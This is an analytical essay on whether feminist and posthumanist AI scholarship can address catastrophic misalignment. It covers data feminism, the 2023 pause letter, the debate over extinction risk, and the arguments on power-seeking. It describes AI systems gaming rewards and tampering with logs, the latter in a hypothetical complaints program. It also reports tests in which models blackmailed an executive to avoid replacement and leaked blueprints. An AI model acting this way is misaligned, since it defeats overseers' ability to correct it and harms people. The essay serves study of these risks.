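# Can feminist and posthumanist scholarship on AI address the risk of catastrophic misalignment?

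## Two bodies of work and the question between them

Feminist and posthumanist scholars of artificial intelligence study the people and institutions around the technology, asking who builds it, who profits, who is harmed and whose knowledge counts. Researchers on catastrophic AI risk start from the system itself, asking whether a sufficiently capable AI could pursue goals that nobody intended and whether people could still stop it. Much of the feminist work belongs to AI ethics, a research community centred on present injustice and accountability. The work on catastrophe belongs mostly to AI safety, which tries to prevent harm from increasingly capable systems. Whether feminist and posthumanist scholarship can address the risk of catastrophic misalignment depends on what each side claims, and a good deal on what "address" means.

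### Data feminism and the analysis of power

Data feminism is a widely used framework in the feminist literature. In *Data Feminism for AI*, Klein and D'Ignazio (2024) adapt to AI research seven principles that they first set out for data science in a 2020 book. The first two are to examine power and to challenge it. The other five are to question binaries such as man and woman and the rankings they hide, treat emotion and bodily experience as sources of knowledge, bring many perspectives together, study the circumstances that produced the data, and credit the workers behind a system. Klein and D'Ignazio propose two more, on the environment and on consent. Their feminism begins with the equality of all genders but is also intersectional. They follow Black feminists and other feminists of colour in treating race, class and gender as forces that act on a person together, and in looking for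 the structures that produce privilege and oppression.

"Power" here follows the definition in *The Power Chapter*, the first chapter of D'Ignazio and Klein's 2020 book *Data Feminism*. It means the current arrangement of structural privilege and structural oppression, in which some groups enjoy unearned advantages because people like them designed the systems, and other groups suffer because nobody designed those systems with them in mind. Power analysis, the method that follows from this definition, involves asking who does the work, whose goals take priority, who benefits, and who gets overlooked or hurt.

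For a map of where to look, the chapter turns to the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, whose *Black Feminist Thought* (1990) introduced the matrix of domination. The matrix has four domains, and the history of American voting illustrates each:

- The structural domain consists of laws and policies. The Fourteenth Amendment of 1868 wrote the words "male citizens" into the Constitution's treatment of voting.
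- The disciplinary domain is the bureaucracy that administers oppression, often without naming any group: literacy tests, photo identification, the removal of names from voter rolls.
- The hegemonic domain is culture and media. An anti-suffrage pamphlet of the 1910s told women that they needed no ballot to clean out a sink spout.
- The interpersonal domain is what individuals live through, such as taking time off from an hourly job to vote and finding one's name gone from the roll.

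Klein and D'Ignazio apply this method to tenant screening. Screening services use eviction records, arrest records and credit scores to predict whether an applicant will pay the rent. The records are poor and come from a housing market with a long history of racial discrimination, so the predictions harm people of colour most. Besides the error rates a statistician might correct, Klein and D'Ignazio ask why landlords can find out almost everything about tenants while tenants have no tool for looking up a landlord's record of unfair evictions. Their answer is partly economic. In 2020 they gave corporate interests a modest place in their analysis, but by 2024 they thought that companies had captured AI research almost entirely and that examining power must therefore include examining capitalism.

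The second principle, challenging power, supplies the remedies. Some are technical projects under different ownership, such as a speech-to-text system that Indigenous-led researchers are training to help revitalise te reo Māori, and a data trust in which ride-hailing drivers pool their records to question their employers. Others are political: unions, regulation, and the freedom to reject an AI system altogether. Klein and D'Ignazio also want evaluation before release, combined with an intersectional analysis of power. One of their examples is a classifier that finds news reports of feminicide, the gender-related killing of women and girls. D'Ignazio designed it with activists who track these killings, and the activists refused to automate the work fully. They doubted that any definition of feminicide would generalise, and they saw the work as a way to honour the dead.

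Klein and D'Ignazio mention alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, in a passage about whose warnings get heard. They contrast people in positions of power, who sound the alarm about "future hypothetical harm", with researchers who document present harm and who are often women, queer people or people of colour. They cite LAION, a collection of images and text for training AI models. Teams led by Black women first documented misogyny and racism in such datasets, but LAION's makers took notice only after white researchers at Stanford had replicated the work. This is good evidence that warnings are heard unequally, but it doesn't show whether the hypothetical harm could happen, because a warning from a privileged person may still be correct.

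### Situated knowledge and critical posthumanism

The claim about warnings draws on an older thesis about knowledge. Haraway (1988), in *Situated Knowledges*, argued that all knowledge comes from a particular social and bodily position, and called the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere the "god trick". She also explicitly rejected relativism, the view that every perspective is as good as any other, though readers sometimes attribute it to her. She argued that a person who claims to stand everywhere equally is also hiding where she stands. Haraway wanted better accounts of a real world, and thought people could reach them by stating their positions, accepting criticism and joining partial views together. She preferred the standpoints of subjugated people because such people are less likely to fall for the god trick, but she insisted that their standpoints are not "innocent" and need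 the same scrutiny. Her thesis gives a reason to ask where an estimate of AI risk comes from, but knowing the source is not enough to justify discarding the estimate. The thesis applies to the critics of AI companies as much as to the companies' founders.

*The Power Chapter* describes a case in which a person's social position helped her notice a problem. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, found that facial-analysis software failed to detect her dark-skinned face but easily detected her lighter-skinned collaborators. It also detected her when she put on a white mask. D'Ignazio and Klein attribute such oversights to what they call the privilege hazard, meaning that people for whom a system works smoothly are badly placed to notice that it fails others. Buolamwini's position explains how she came to notice the fault, but the test with the mask established that it was real, and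 anyone with the software could then check it.

Critical posthumanism extends the argument about position from groups of humans to humanity as a whole. Its proponents hold that humans are neither separate from other beings and machines nor ranked above them. Ferrando (2013), in *Posthumanism, Transhumanism, Antihumanism, Metahumanism, and New Materialisms*, traces the movement to feminist literary critics of the 1990s. The historical reason Ferrando gives is that the ranking that set humans above animals also ranked humans among themselves, leaving women, enslaved people and others at the margins of what counted as human. *The Transversal Post Humanities in the 21st Century* distinguishes criticism of Western humanism from criticism of human-centredness. Someone can criticise humanism and remain entirely human-centred, or criticise human-centredness and keep humanist values, but critical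 posthumanists pursue both criticisms fully. The best-known representatives include the philosopher Rosi Braidotti and the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, who extends the word "cognition" to other organisms and to machines. Braidotti (2018), in *A Theoretical Framework for the Critical Posthumanities*, describes the knower as relational and embodied. A relational approach, in this sense, explains or judges a thing by its relations of dependence, care and power rather than by its properties in isolation.

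Transhumanism is a different movement with a similar name. Transhumanists want to enhance human beings through science and technology, for example by radically extending life or uploading minds to computers, and some of them use "posthuman" for the beings that humans might one day become. Ferrando calls the movement an "ultra-humanism" because it takes the Enlightenment's faith in reason and progress further. Posthumanists, by contrast, give up the primacy of humans without giving primacy to anything else, including machines, according to Ferrando. A reader who confuses the two movements might wrongly suppose that critical posthumanists would welcome rule by superior machines. But posthumanists still have to explain why a loss of human control would be bad if, as Susen (2022) puts it in *Reflections on the (Post-)Human Condition*, they wish to replace "species supremacism" with "species egalitarianism".

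### Misalignment and three neighbouring dangers

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. This can happen without malice on anyone's part. For example, a company might train a program to handle customers' complaints. The managers want problems solved, but software cannot easily count solved problems, so the developers reward the program for every complaint it marks as closed. During training, the program tries many behaviours, and the training procedure strengthens those that earn more reward. If the program works properly through 100 complaints, it closes perhaps 60, because some problems have no quick answer. It can close all 100 by sending a polite stock reply and marking each case closed. Training therefore strengthens the use of stock replies, which raises the program's score but leaves the customers' problems unsolved.

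Feminist critics of corporate power will find the pattern familiar. Klein and D'Ignazio describe companies whose profit models omit environmental damage, worsening jobs and incursions on civil rights, and which neglect whatever the models omit. In both cases, a measure stands in for something larger and displaces it. But a company's directors may know about the damage and accept it because they receive the profit. The developers of the complaints program get a result they did not want and may not notice for some time.

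Catastrophic misalignment is misalignment in a system capable enough to cause mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Existential risk is a wider term for any risk, from AI or another source, of human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Most accounts of how misalignment could become catastrophic involve a goal-directed system, meaning one whose behaviour is best predicted by assuming that it will keep steering towards some outcome when obstacles change. The complaints program would fit this definition if it began to delete complaints when the managers blocked the stock reply, and then altered the log when they blocked deletion. Assuming that it was steering towards a high count would predict its behaviour better than any list of its habits. Some researchers add a formal argument that capable systems with very different goals would tend to seek power,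 because power is useful for nearly any goal. A reader could accept everything about the complaints program and still doubt the power-seeking argument.

People often confuse misalignment with three other dangers. In misuse, a person directs a system to do harm, such as planning an attack, and the system complies. In power concentration, a small group uses AI to gain lasting control over a state or an economy. Here too the systems may obey perfectly, and their obedience is dangerous because a would-be dictator no longer has to persuade soldiers and officials. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces the labour and participation on which institutions depend. It can happen without anyone plotting it or any system disobeying, because a government that can do without its citizens' work and taxes has less reason to listen to them.

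The dangers can worsen one another, but they call for different responses, and a remedy for one may aggravate another. For example, a technique that makes AI systems follow instructions more faithfully reduces misalignment but also makes those systems more useful to a would-be dictator. A power analysis also applies more readily to some of the dangers than to others. It is obvious who gains from a coup, whereas a misalignment catastrophe may benefit nobody, not even the company's owners. A power analysis still applies to the earlier decision to release a system before anyone has tested it properly, because some people benefit from that decision.

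### Four tests

To "address" catastrophic misalignment could mean at least four things, and each makes a separate test:

| Test | What an approach must do to pass |
|---|---|
| Cause | Explain why a system comes to pursue something nobody intended |
| Evidence | Help to weigh the evidence that this is happening or could happen |
| Remedy | Yield a measure that would make it less likely or less harmful |
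| Value | Say why the outcome would be bad, and for whom |

An approach may pass one test and fail another. Suppose that the staff who used to answer the complaints demand, through their union, that a person read a sample of closed cases every week. Even if they know nothing about how training works, this measure would expose the stock replies within days. It passes the test of remedy but does not help explain the cause. An engineer who can explain how the reward produced the behaviour passes the test of cause, but may not know which customers went unanswered or how that harmed them. The test of evidence is separate from both. If the program altered the log, a scholar of situated knowledge would rightly ask who ran the investigation and what they stood to gain from its result. Somebody would still have to read the log and decide whether it shows a persistent aim or a fault in the set-up.

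Without these distinctions, the argument can easily repeat itself without being settled. A defender of feminist scholarship correctly points to its remedies, and a critic replies, also correctly, that it does not explain the cause.

Neither side is uniform. The feminist literature that Klein and D'Ignazio survey runs from Alison Adam's *Artificial Knowing* (1998), a critique of AI's claims to universality, to feminist machine-learning models and feminist influences on policy. Recent work has put their framework to practical use. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) applies it, along with a feminist ethics of care, to data annotation, the human labelling from which many AI systems learn, and warns of "participation-washing", in which developers consult people without sharing power. *AI for Abolition?* (2025) draws on the same principles to propose a way of assessing "value alignment" between language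 models and people who work for transformative and restorative justice. Alignment in that sense is a fit between a model and a community's values, which a model could lack without pursuing any goal. AI safety is just as mixed. Some of its researchers expect a catastrophe, while others think one improbable but worth guarding against, and their subjects range from neural networks to institutions and coups.

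Many of the feminist and posthumanist scholars never offered a theory of misalignment. Haraway wrote in 1988 about scientific objectivity, and Collins wrote in 1990 about Black women's knowledge and the systems of power around them, so it would be silly to fault either for having no account of reward and training. A failed test counts against a scholar only if she, or someone who relies on her, has claimed that her work can address misalignment.

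## The 2023 call for an AI pause and the claim that extinction talk distracts

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale technological risks. More than 30,000 people have signed it. The institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. It wanted laboratories and independent experts to spend the time agreeing on safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. If the laboratories would not stop, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. It also proposed new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to identify synthetic media, and legal liability for harm. Its reasons ranged from propaganda and the automation of jobs to "nonhuman minds" that might outnumber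 and replace people.

The letter's first citation is to a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", after its comparison of language models to parrots that string words together by probability. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, criticised the letter on 31 March 2023 in a statement through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023), which Gebru founded. They endorsed some of the letter's proposals, including watermarks, which they had suggested themselves, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They argued that talk of powerful digital minds makes people trust the output too readily and shifts responsibility from the builders to the machine. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to answer for their products' output. They also wanted a say for the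 people most affected, such as gig workers, artists, and the workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering models' outputs.

The four also wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, and listed worker exploitation and data theft, synthetic media, and the concentration of power. This is too strong, because the institute asked about propaganda, proposed a remedy for synthetic media, and wrote that "unelected tech leaders" must not make decisions about AI. The criticism is right about workers and data, because the letter mentions neither the people who filter outputs nor those whose work companies took for training. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff replied that they were also concerned about discrimination, labour and economic power, and that these and the larger dangers were "not mutually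 exclusive challenges".

### What counts as existential

Eleanor Drage and Kerry McInerney took a milder line in *The Future of Life Open Letter*, an episode of their podcast The Good Robot. They are feminist researchers at the University of Cambridge and work closely with people who study existential risk. Drage said that they did not want to belittle that risk, and that they wanted to "join the dots" between racism and sexism in today's systems and the larger, less probable dangers. McInerney objected that the pause treats the models as an inevitable part of the future. She also expected the few companies able to train such models to be just as far ahead when the pause ended.

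They argued that race and gender shape the debate in two ways. The first, which Klein and D'Ignazio also describe, is in who gets believed. Journalists listened when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google and gave warnings, some of which women and people of colour had been giving for years. The second is in what counts as "existential". Drage and McInerney draw on *Calamity Theory*, a book criticising the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and say that in his terms a genocide is a drop in the ocean. McInerney adds that Indigenous peoples in many parts of the world have already lived through an apocalypse. If only a threat to humanity as a whole counts as existential, the complete destruction of one people does not. Bostrom's definition also covers a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and somebody has to decide what those prospects are. Drage objects that Bostrom counts a plateau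 in intelligence as such a loss, and McInerney finds the ambition to keep raising intelligence uncomfortably close to eugenics.

These are serious points about value. They give a reason to ask who would suffer most in a catastrophe that left some people alive, and whose idea of a good future a safety programme protects, but they don't make a loss of control more or less likely. McInerney also calls the water and electricity that data centres consume "the real existential risk", but she does not argue that this consumption could end humanity, so she uses the term differently from Bostrom.

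Critics of the letter claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harm, serves AI companies, descends from eugenic and transhumanist thought, and credits AI systems with abilities they lack. These claims are easy to confuse, but only the last directly concerns whether a catastrophe could happen.

### Does talk of extinction draw attention away?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim that extinction talk distracts in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read five about immediate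 dangers, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Across the three experiments, participants rated what harm AI could cause, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

If extinction talk distracts, the people who read the extinction headlines should rate immediate harms lower. The headlines had these effects:

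| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
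| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The P-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The adjustment makes the test stricter because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and with so many tests a few will look impressive by luck. Researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05. By that standard, the extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, and in February they also raised concern about immediate harm. One result from May does point towards distraction, because readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harm 0.42 points lower. That result narrowly misses the threshold, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. Participants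 in June also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

These results count against the idea that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or lost jobs, but they can't show whether the same holds for a foundation or a parliament. A participant can rate both dangers highly, whereas a foundation that spends a million dollars on one problem can't spend it on another, and a parliamentary committee has limited time. Experiments with five headlines also can't show the effects of years of coverage. In the University of Zurich announcement of the study, Emma Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The commentary *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the same experiments as proof that the distraction claim is false, but they don't support so strong a conclusion.

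Warnings of extinction may not attract much public attention in any case. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy groups, argue that such warnings have produced no sustained mobilisation and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. But a message that leaves most people unmoved could still influence a few donors and officials.

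AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates the social effects of automated systems, thinks that extinction talk has been a distraction. Its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), cites $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research. It also describes a fellowship through which the foundation placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. This is good evidence of influence, but to show distraction one would also have to know what the donors and senators would have done otherwise. A donor who gives because he fears extinction might never have paid for an audit of tenant screening.

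### Interests and ancestry

Mitchell made the claim about interests within days of the letter. According to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, she said the letter promoted a narrative "that benefits the supporters of FLI". Elon Musk, one of those supporters, signed the letter and had co-founded OpenAI. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that his foundation gave FLI about $4.2 million in 2021 and was its largest listed donor. Loi and colleagues explain why a company might like to talk about superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities in most domains. The company keeps its profits if the technology stays under control, and profits no longer matter if it doesn't. The company's safety research also makes it look responsible and costs it less than answering for present harms.

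The explanation fits a company's publicity better than it fits the letter, in which the institute asked companies to stop work on their most important products. But suppose everyone who signed stood to gain. The philosopher Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that a well-designed safety procedure filters out attacks on the motives of people who give warnings, unless those motives bear on the credibility of the advice. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. In January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the booster rockets, warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. NASA officials objected to delaying the launch, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and the seven people on board died.

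An analysis of power would have helped NASA before the Challenger launch. Asking who stood to lose from a delay would have raised suspicion of the managers, not the engineers. But the launch was dangerous because of how cold affected the seals, and someone had to know about that. With AI, the interests are harder to sort out because some of the people who warn about the technology also sell it. Their interests matter most when outsiders have to take a company's word for what its system can do, which is a good argument for the disclosure that DAIR demanded.

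In a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres ask how artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with human-level abilities across most mental tasks, became a dominant goal of AI research (as presented in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*). They trace the values behind that goal to eugenics. TESCREAL is their acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Besides transhumanists, these overlapping movements include people who want to settle space, people who try to do the most good with limited money, and people who think that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in ethics. According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary, also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the article divides eugenics into an earlier wave that tried to control who had children and a later one that looks to genetic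 technology and individual choice.

A belief's origins don't determine whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the ideas of correlation and regression, which epidemiologists use without sharing his views on breeding. Critics can also apply the label more widely than the history justifies. *Tech Elite's AI Ideologies Have Racist Foundations, Say AI Ethicists* (People of Color in Tech, 2023) reports that Gebru wrote in May 2023 that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had fully aligned himself with the bundle, because he had written about "rogue AI" and cited people like Bostrom.

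Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, grants that the label helps outsiders notice assumptions that many people in Silicon Valley share, but objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as if they held all of them. Brennan's examples include the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research because he expects it to wipe out humanity, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks people would die if AI that could save them were delayed. Torres and Gebru put both men in the bundle. If one tradition produced both, it can hardly explain why one expects a catastrophe. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is factual, since anyone who believes AI might cause extinction within 30 years will worry about it, longtermist or not. Brennan is mostly right, though philosophy still affects how much a person would ask others to sacrifice to prevent extinction.

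Gebru and Torres also recommend that researchers build well-scoped systems, meant for stated tasks, instead of AGI. This recommendation doesn't depend on the history. Engineers can test a translation program by checking its translations, but nobody can write a complete test for a system meant to do any task. A laboratory that followed this advice would be less likely to build the general, autonomous systems that worry safety researchers most, so the advice is a remedy for catastrophic misalignment, even though Gebru and Torres reject the usual reasons for fearing it.

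### Accepting the risk but not the arithmetic

AlgorithmWatch shows that a critic can dislike talk of superintelligence without denying long-term risk, which Loi and colleagues say they take seriously. They object to treating superintelligence as inevitable, because the debate then turns to how to align it and citizens never get to ask which systems they want. They also object to a common longtermist calculation that multiplies even a 1 per cent chance of extinction by an almost infinite number of future people, so that no violation of anyone's rights today can ever weigh as much. The 1 per cent is itself a matter of judgement, since researchers get such figures by polling experts and not by counting past cases.

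Loi and colleagues argue that human rights violations could also lead to disaster by eroding democracy, which would make coordination fail and leave societies unable to deal with existential threats. They call this route about as plausible as misalignment but present no evidence for the comparison, and they acknowledge that the bias they suspect in longtermist reasoning needs empirical research. Their argument does suggest a remedy, because institutions that can hold a company to account for discrimination might also be able to stop it from releasing a dangerous system.

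The charge of treating superintelligence as inevitable fits Sam Altman of OpenAI, whom the critics quote as confident that his company knows how to build AGI, but not the people who asked for a pause. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. A ban would be pointless if superintelligence were inevitable. The institute's language has also moved closer to its critics'. Its *Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026 warns against replacing people with machines and "concentrating power in unaccountable institutions".

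The objection to the arithmetic is strong against longtermists, but it does not defeat Price's argument. His principle is that the worse a possible disaster would be, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it, and he counts only the deaths of the eight billion people now alive. At odds of one in a thousand, the expected loss would be eight million lives. Loi and colleagues could reply that nobody knows the odds. Price answers that people who manage risk often have to rely on contested expert judgement. Before the *Challenger* disaster, NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100, and there were no large trials to settle the matter. Price has the stronger case on whether to ignore the risk, but his principle cannot determine how much to spend on it or whether a six-month pause would reduce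 it.

### The Sanders panel and the question of capability

The dispute resurfaced in spring 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders, long an advocate of workers' rights, hosted a panel on "The Existential Threat of AI" with guests including Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and the AI researcher David Krueger. Sanders said that the richest and most powerful people in the world were building "a runaway train with no brakes", and he wanted an international treaty like those on nuclear weapons. Bender and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, played clips of the panel on their podcast and attacked it with their guest, the technology-policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal (Bender and Hanna, 2026, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*).

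Maréchal objected mainly to how the panel assigned responsibility. She said that nobody thinks nuclear bombs make decisions, but that the panel attributed all agency to an imaginary future being and ignored the people who build and sell AI. Sanders had named those people in his opening remarks, though, and Bender conceded that Krueger sounded as if he held the companies partly accountable. Companies can be responsible for an AI system even if it acts against their wishes, just as an owner is responsible for a dog that bites against hers.

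Hanna said that SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that never became law, had crowded out policy on discrimination, labour and copyright, but she did not name a bill that failed for this reason. Bender recalled that one of the Senate's nine AI Insight Forums had dealt entirely with existential risk, which left eight for other subjects. Hanna was frustrated that Sanders mentioned labour and data centres only in passing on the panel, but Maréchal had seen him appear with union leaders at a press conference a few weeks earlier and thought he was "really on point" about workers.

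Maréchal also rejected the suggestion that policies against discrimination might also reduce existential risk. She called this impossible, "because the X-risk thing is made up". Her conclusion follows only if the risk is zero. If she is wrong about the risk, the disclosure of training data and model designs that DAIR wants would help anyone investigating a dangerous system. She was also wrong to claim an "overwhelming scientific consensus" on her side. Price finds major figures in both camps, and Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the probability of outcomes such as human extinction at 5 per cent.

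The remaining claim is about what the systems can do. Krueger told Sanders that progress had consistently exceeded expectations. Hanna replied that such statements rely on bad tests such as SWE-bench, which measures how well a model fixes problems in real software. The best score rose from 2 per cent in late 2023 to 93.9 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but Hanna doubted that the test reflects real work, and Bender suspected that its problems were in the training data. They had a good case. Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) that OpenAI itself gave up on a widely used version of the test in February 2026, after an audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. But a faulty test leaves a system's ability uncertain without showing that the ability is missing.

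Maréchal described the worry as being about a conscious, "super sentient" being. In the clips, neither Sanders nor Krueger says that AI is or will be conscious, and a system can be goal-directed without being conscious. Krueger spoke of agents, systems that act for long periods without supervision. Bender described the same systems as "synthetic text extruding machines" that people connect to other software, which leads to "random actions" in the world. She and Krueger therefore agree that the systems can act, but disagree about whether the actions are random or steer towards an outcome. As evidence of steering, Tegmark cited an experiment in which a model, told that it would be shut down, threatened to reveal an executive's affair. Bender answered that the researchers had been writing interactive fiction with a language model, and that the threat was part of the story.

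## Tests in which AI models act against instructions

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran the blackmail experiment that Tegmark cited and Bender dismissed as interactive fiction. Researchers who fear catastrophic misalignment treat such experiments as evidence for an argument they were making years before any model behaved this way. The argument is about what training does to a system and how the system then uses its abilities. Critics say that analyses of power miss this part of the problem.

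### Six premises

Joe Carlsmith set out a leading version of the argument in a report for Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, lists its premises before attacking it. Carlsmith holds that by 2070:

1. **Possibility.** People will be able to build, at a bearable cost, powerful AI systems that act as agents.
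2. **Incentives.** They will have strong incentives to do so.
3. **Alignment difficulty.** Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. **Power-seeking.** Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. **Disempowerment.** The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost its power.
6. **Catastrophe.** That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

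Carlsmith assigns each premise a probability assuming the earlier ones hold, so the probabilities multiply. A person can therefore find every premise likely and still think catastrophe improbable. Someone who gave every premise 80 per cent would get a 26 per cent chance of catastrophe, and someone who gave each 50 per cent would get less than 2 per cent.

Power analysis can already explain a lot about incentives and about why a company would deploy a system that only looks safe. It is less clear what it could add on whether aligned systems are hard to build and whether misaligned ones would seek power. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) examined the evidence then available for those two claims. She found strong evidence that systems exploit badly chosen rewards, as the complaints program does with its stock replies. In one of more than 70 recorded examples,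 OpenAI rewarded a program for hitting targets along a boat race course, and the program drove in circles, crashing and catching fire, because that earned the most points.

Hadshar found weaker evidence for a second route to misalignment, in which the reward is correct but the system learns a different goal that happened to coincide with it during training. Researchers trained one program in mazes where the cheese always lay in the upper right-hand corner. When they moved the cheese, the program still went to the corner. Every example she found came from a demonstration, and nobody could prove that the systems had learned a goal at all. She found no convincing real-world case of power-seeking, and in 2023 the argument that AI systems would seek power rested mostly on theory. She called the evidence as a whole "concerning but inconclusive". She had interviewed six researchers, all working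 on existential risk, and acknowledged that she had spoken to no sceptics. Several told her that experiments were only a small part of why they were concerned.

### A theorem about shutdown

The theory starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that some things, such as survival and resources, are useful for almost any goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed part of this idea mathematically. They describe the world as a set of states, each with a reward, and actions that lead from one state to another. An optimal agent always takes the actions that earn the most reward.

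A hypothetical machine can reach five end states, all equally far away. In one it is off for good, and in each of the other four it keeps running in a different place. Each end state is given a random reward, drawn independently from the same range of numbers, and the machine goes to the one with the highest reward and stays there. All five are equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is the best end state in one case out of five. In the other four cases, the machine has to avoid shutdown to reach the best end state. With 100 end states, it would have to avoid shutdown in 99 cases out of 100, even if nobody had given it a survival instinct.

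The proof does not depend on random draws, because it works for any five different rewards. These can be assigned to the five end states in 120 orders, and the highest reward falls on shutdown in 24 of them and on another end state in 96. For a much wider class of environments, Turner and colleagues prove that the arrangements of rewards favouring a given dead end never outnumber those favouring the alternatives, at least for an agent that cares about its average reward in the long run. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by the average reward an optimal agent could expect from a given position. By this measure, keeping options open is a way of seeking power. If rewards are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect 0.5, while an agent that can still choose between two can expect about 0.67 because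 it will take the better one.

Developers try to choose good rewards rather than random ones, and training rarely produces optimal behaviour. Turner and colleagues concede both objections, and add that they do not yet understand formally when power-seeking would disempower anyone else. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), partly answers the objection about optimality by showing that a wide range of decision rules produce the same tendency to seek power. It does not explain why anyone should expect a trained model's goals to resemble a random draw.

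Thorstad supports this point with an example about his own values. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. A mathematician could rearrange his values to rank robbery first, and could add blackmail and murder to the list, after which most arrangements would favour a crime. None of this makes Thorstad any more likely to commit one. He also shows that the counting depends on how one divides up the world. In the example with five end states, suppose that engineers replaced shutdown with six harmless states, in each of which the machine only counts sheep. The best of the ten end states would then be harmless in six cases out of ten. If a sophisticated machine would treat the six as much the same, the number of states is not a good guide to its behaviour.

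The theorem establishes that avoiding shutdown would serve most possible goals, but Thorstad is right that it gives no probability that a trained model will have one of those goals. Even a model that did might not pursue power very far. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he doesn't rob banks to get it. The argument for catastrophe needs systems that would accept humanity's disempowerment as a consequence of pursuing their goals. Carlsmith tried to avoid assuming that AI systems are perfect maximisers, so his version of the argument does not fail if the theorem does, but he still needs a reason to expect systems that would accept that outcome.

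Thorstad doubts that language models would pursue a goal by plainly immoral means, because they understand morality rather well. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence about what a model will do when it has access to email and something obstructs the task it has been given.

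### Blackmail in a simulated company

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 by giving it access to emails at a fictional company, as Willison recounts in *Agentic Misalignment*. The emails implied that another system would soon replace the model and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. In a larger 2025 study, also called *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic put 16 leading models from across the industry into simulated companies where they could read emails and act without supervision. VentureBeat reported blackmail rates of up to 96 per cent. Models also leaked defence blueprints and, in extreme scenarios, took actions that could have led to a person's death.

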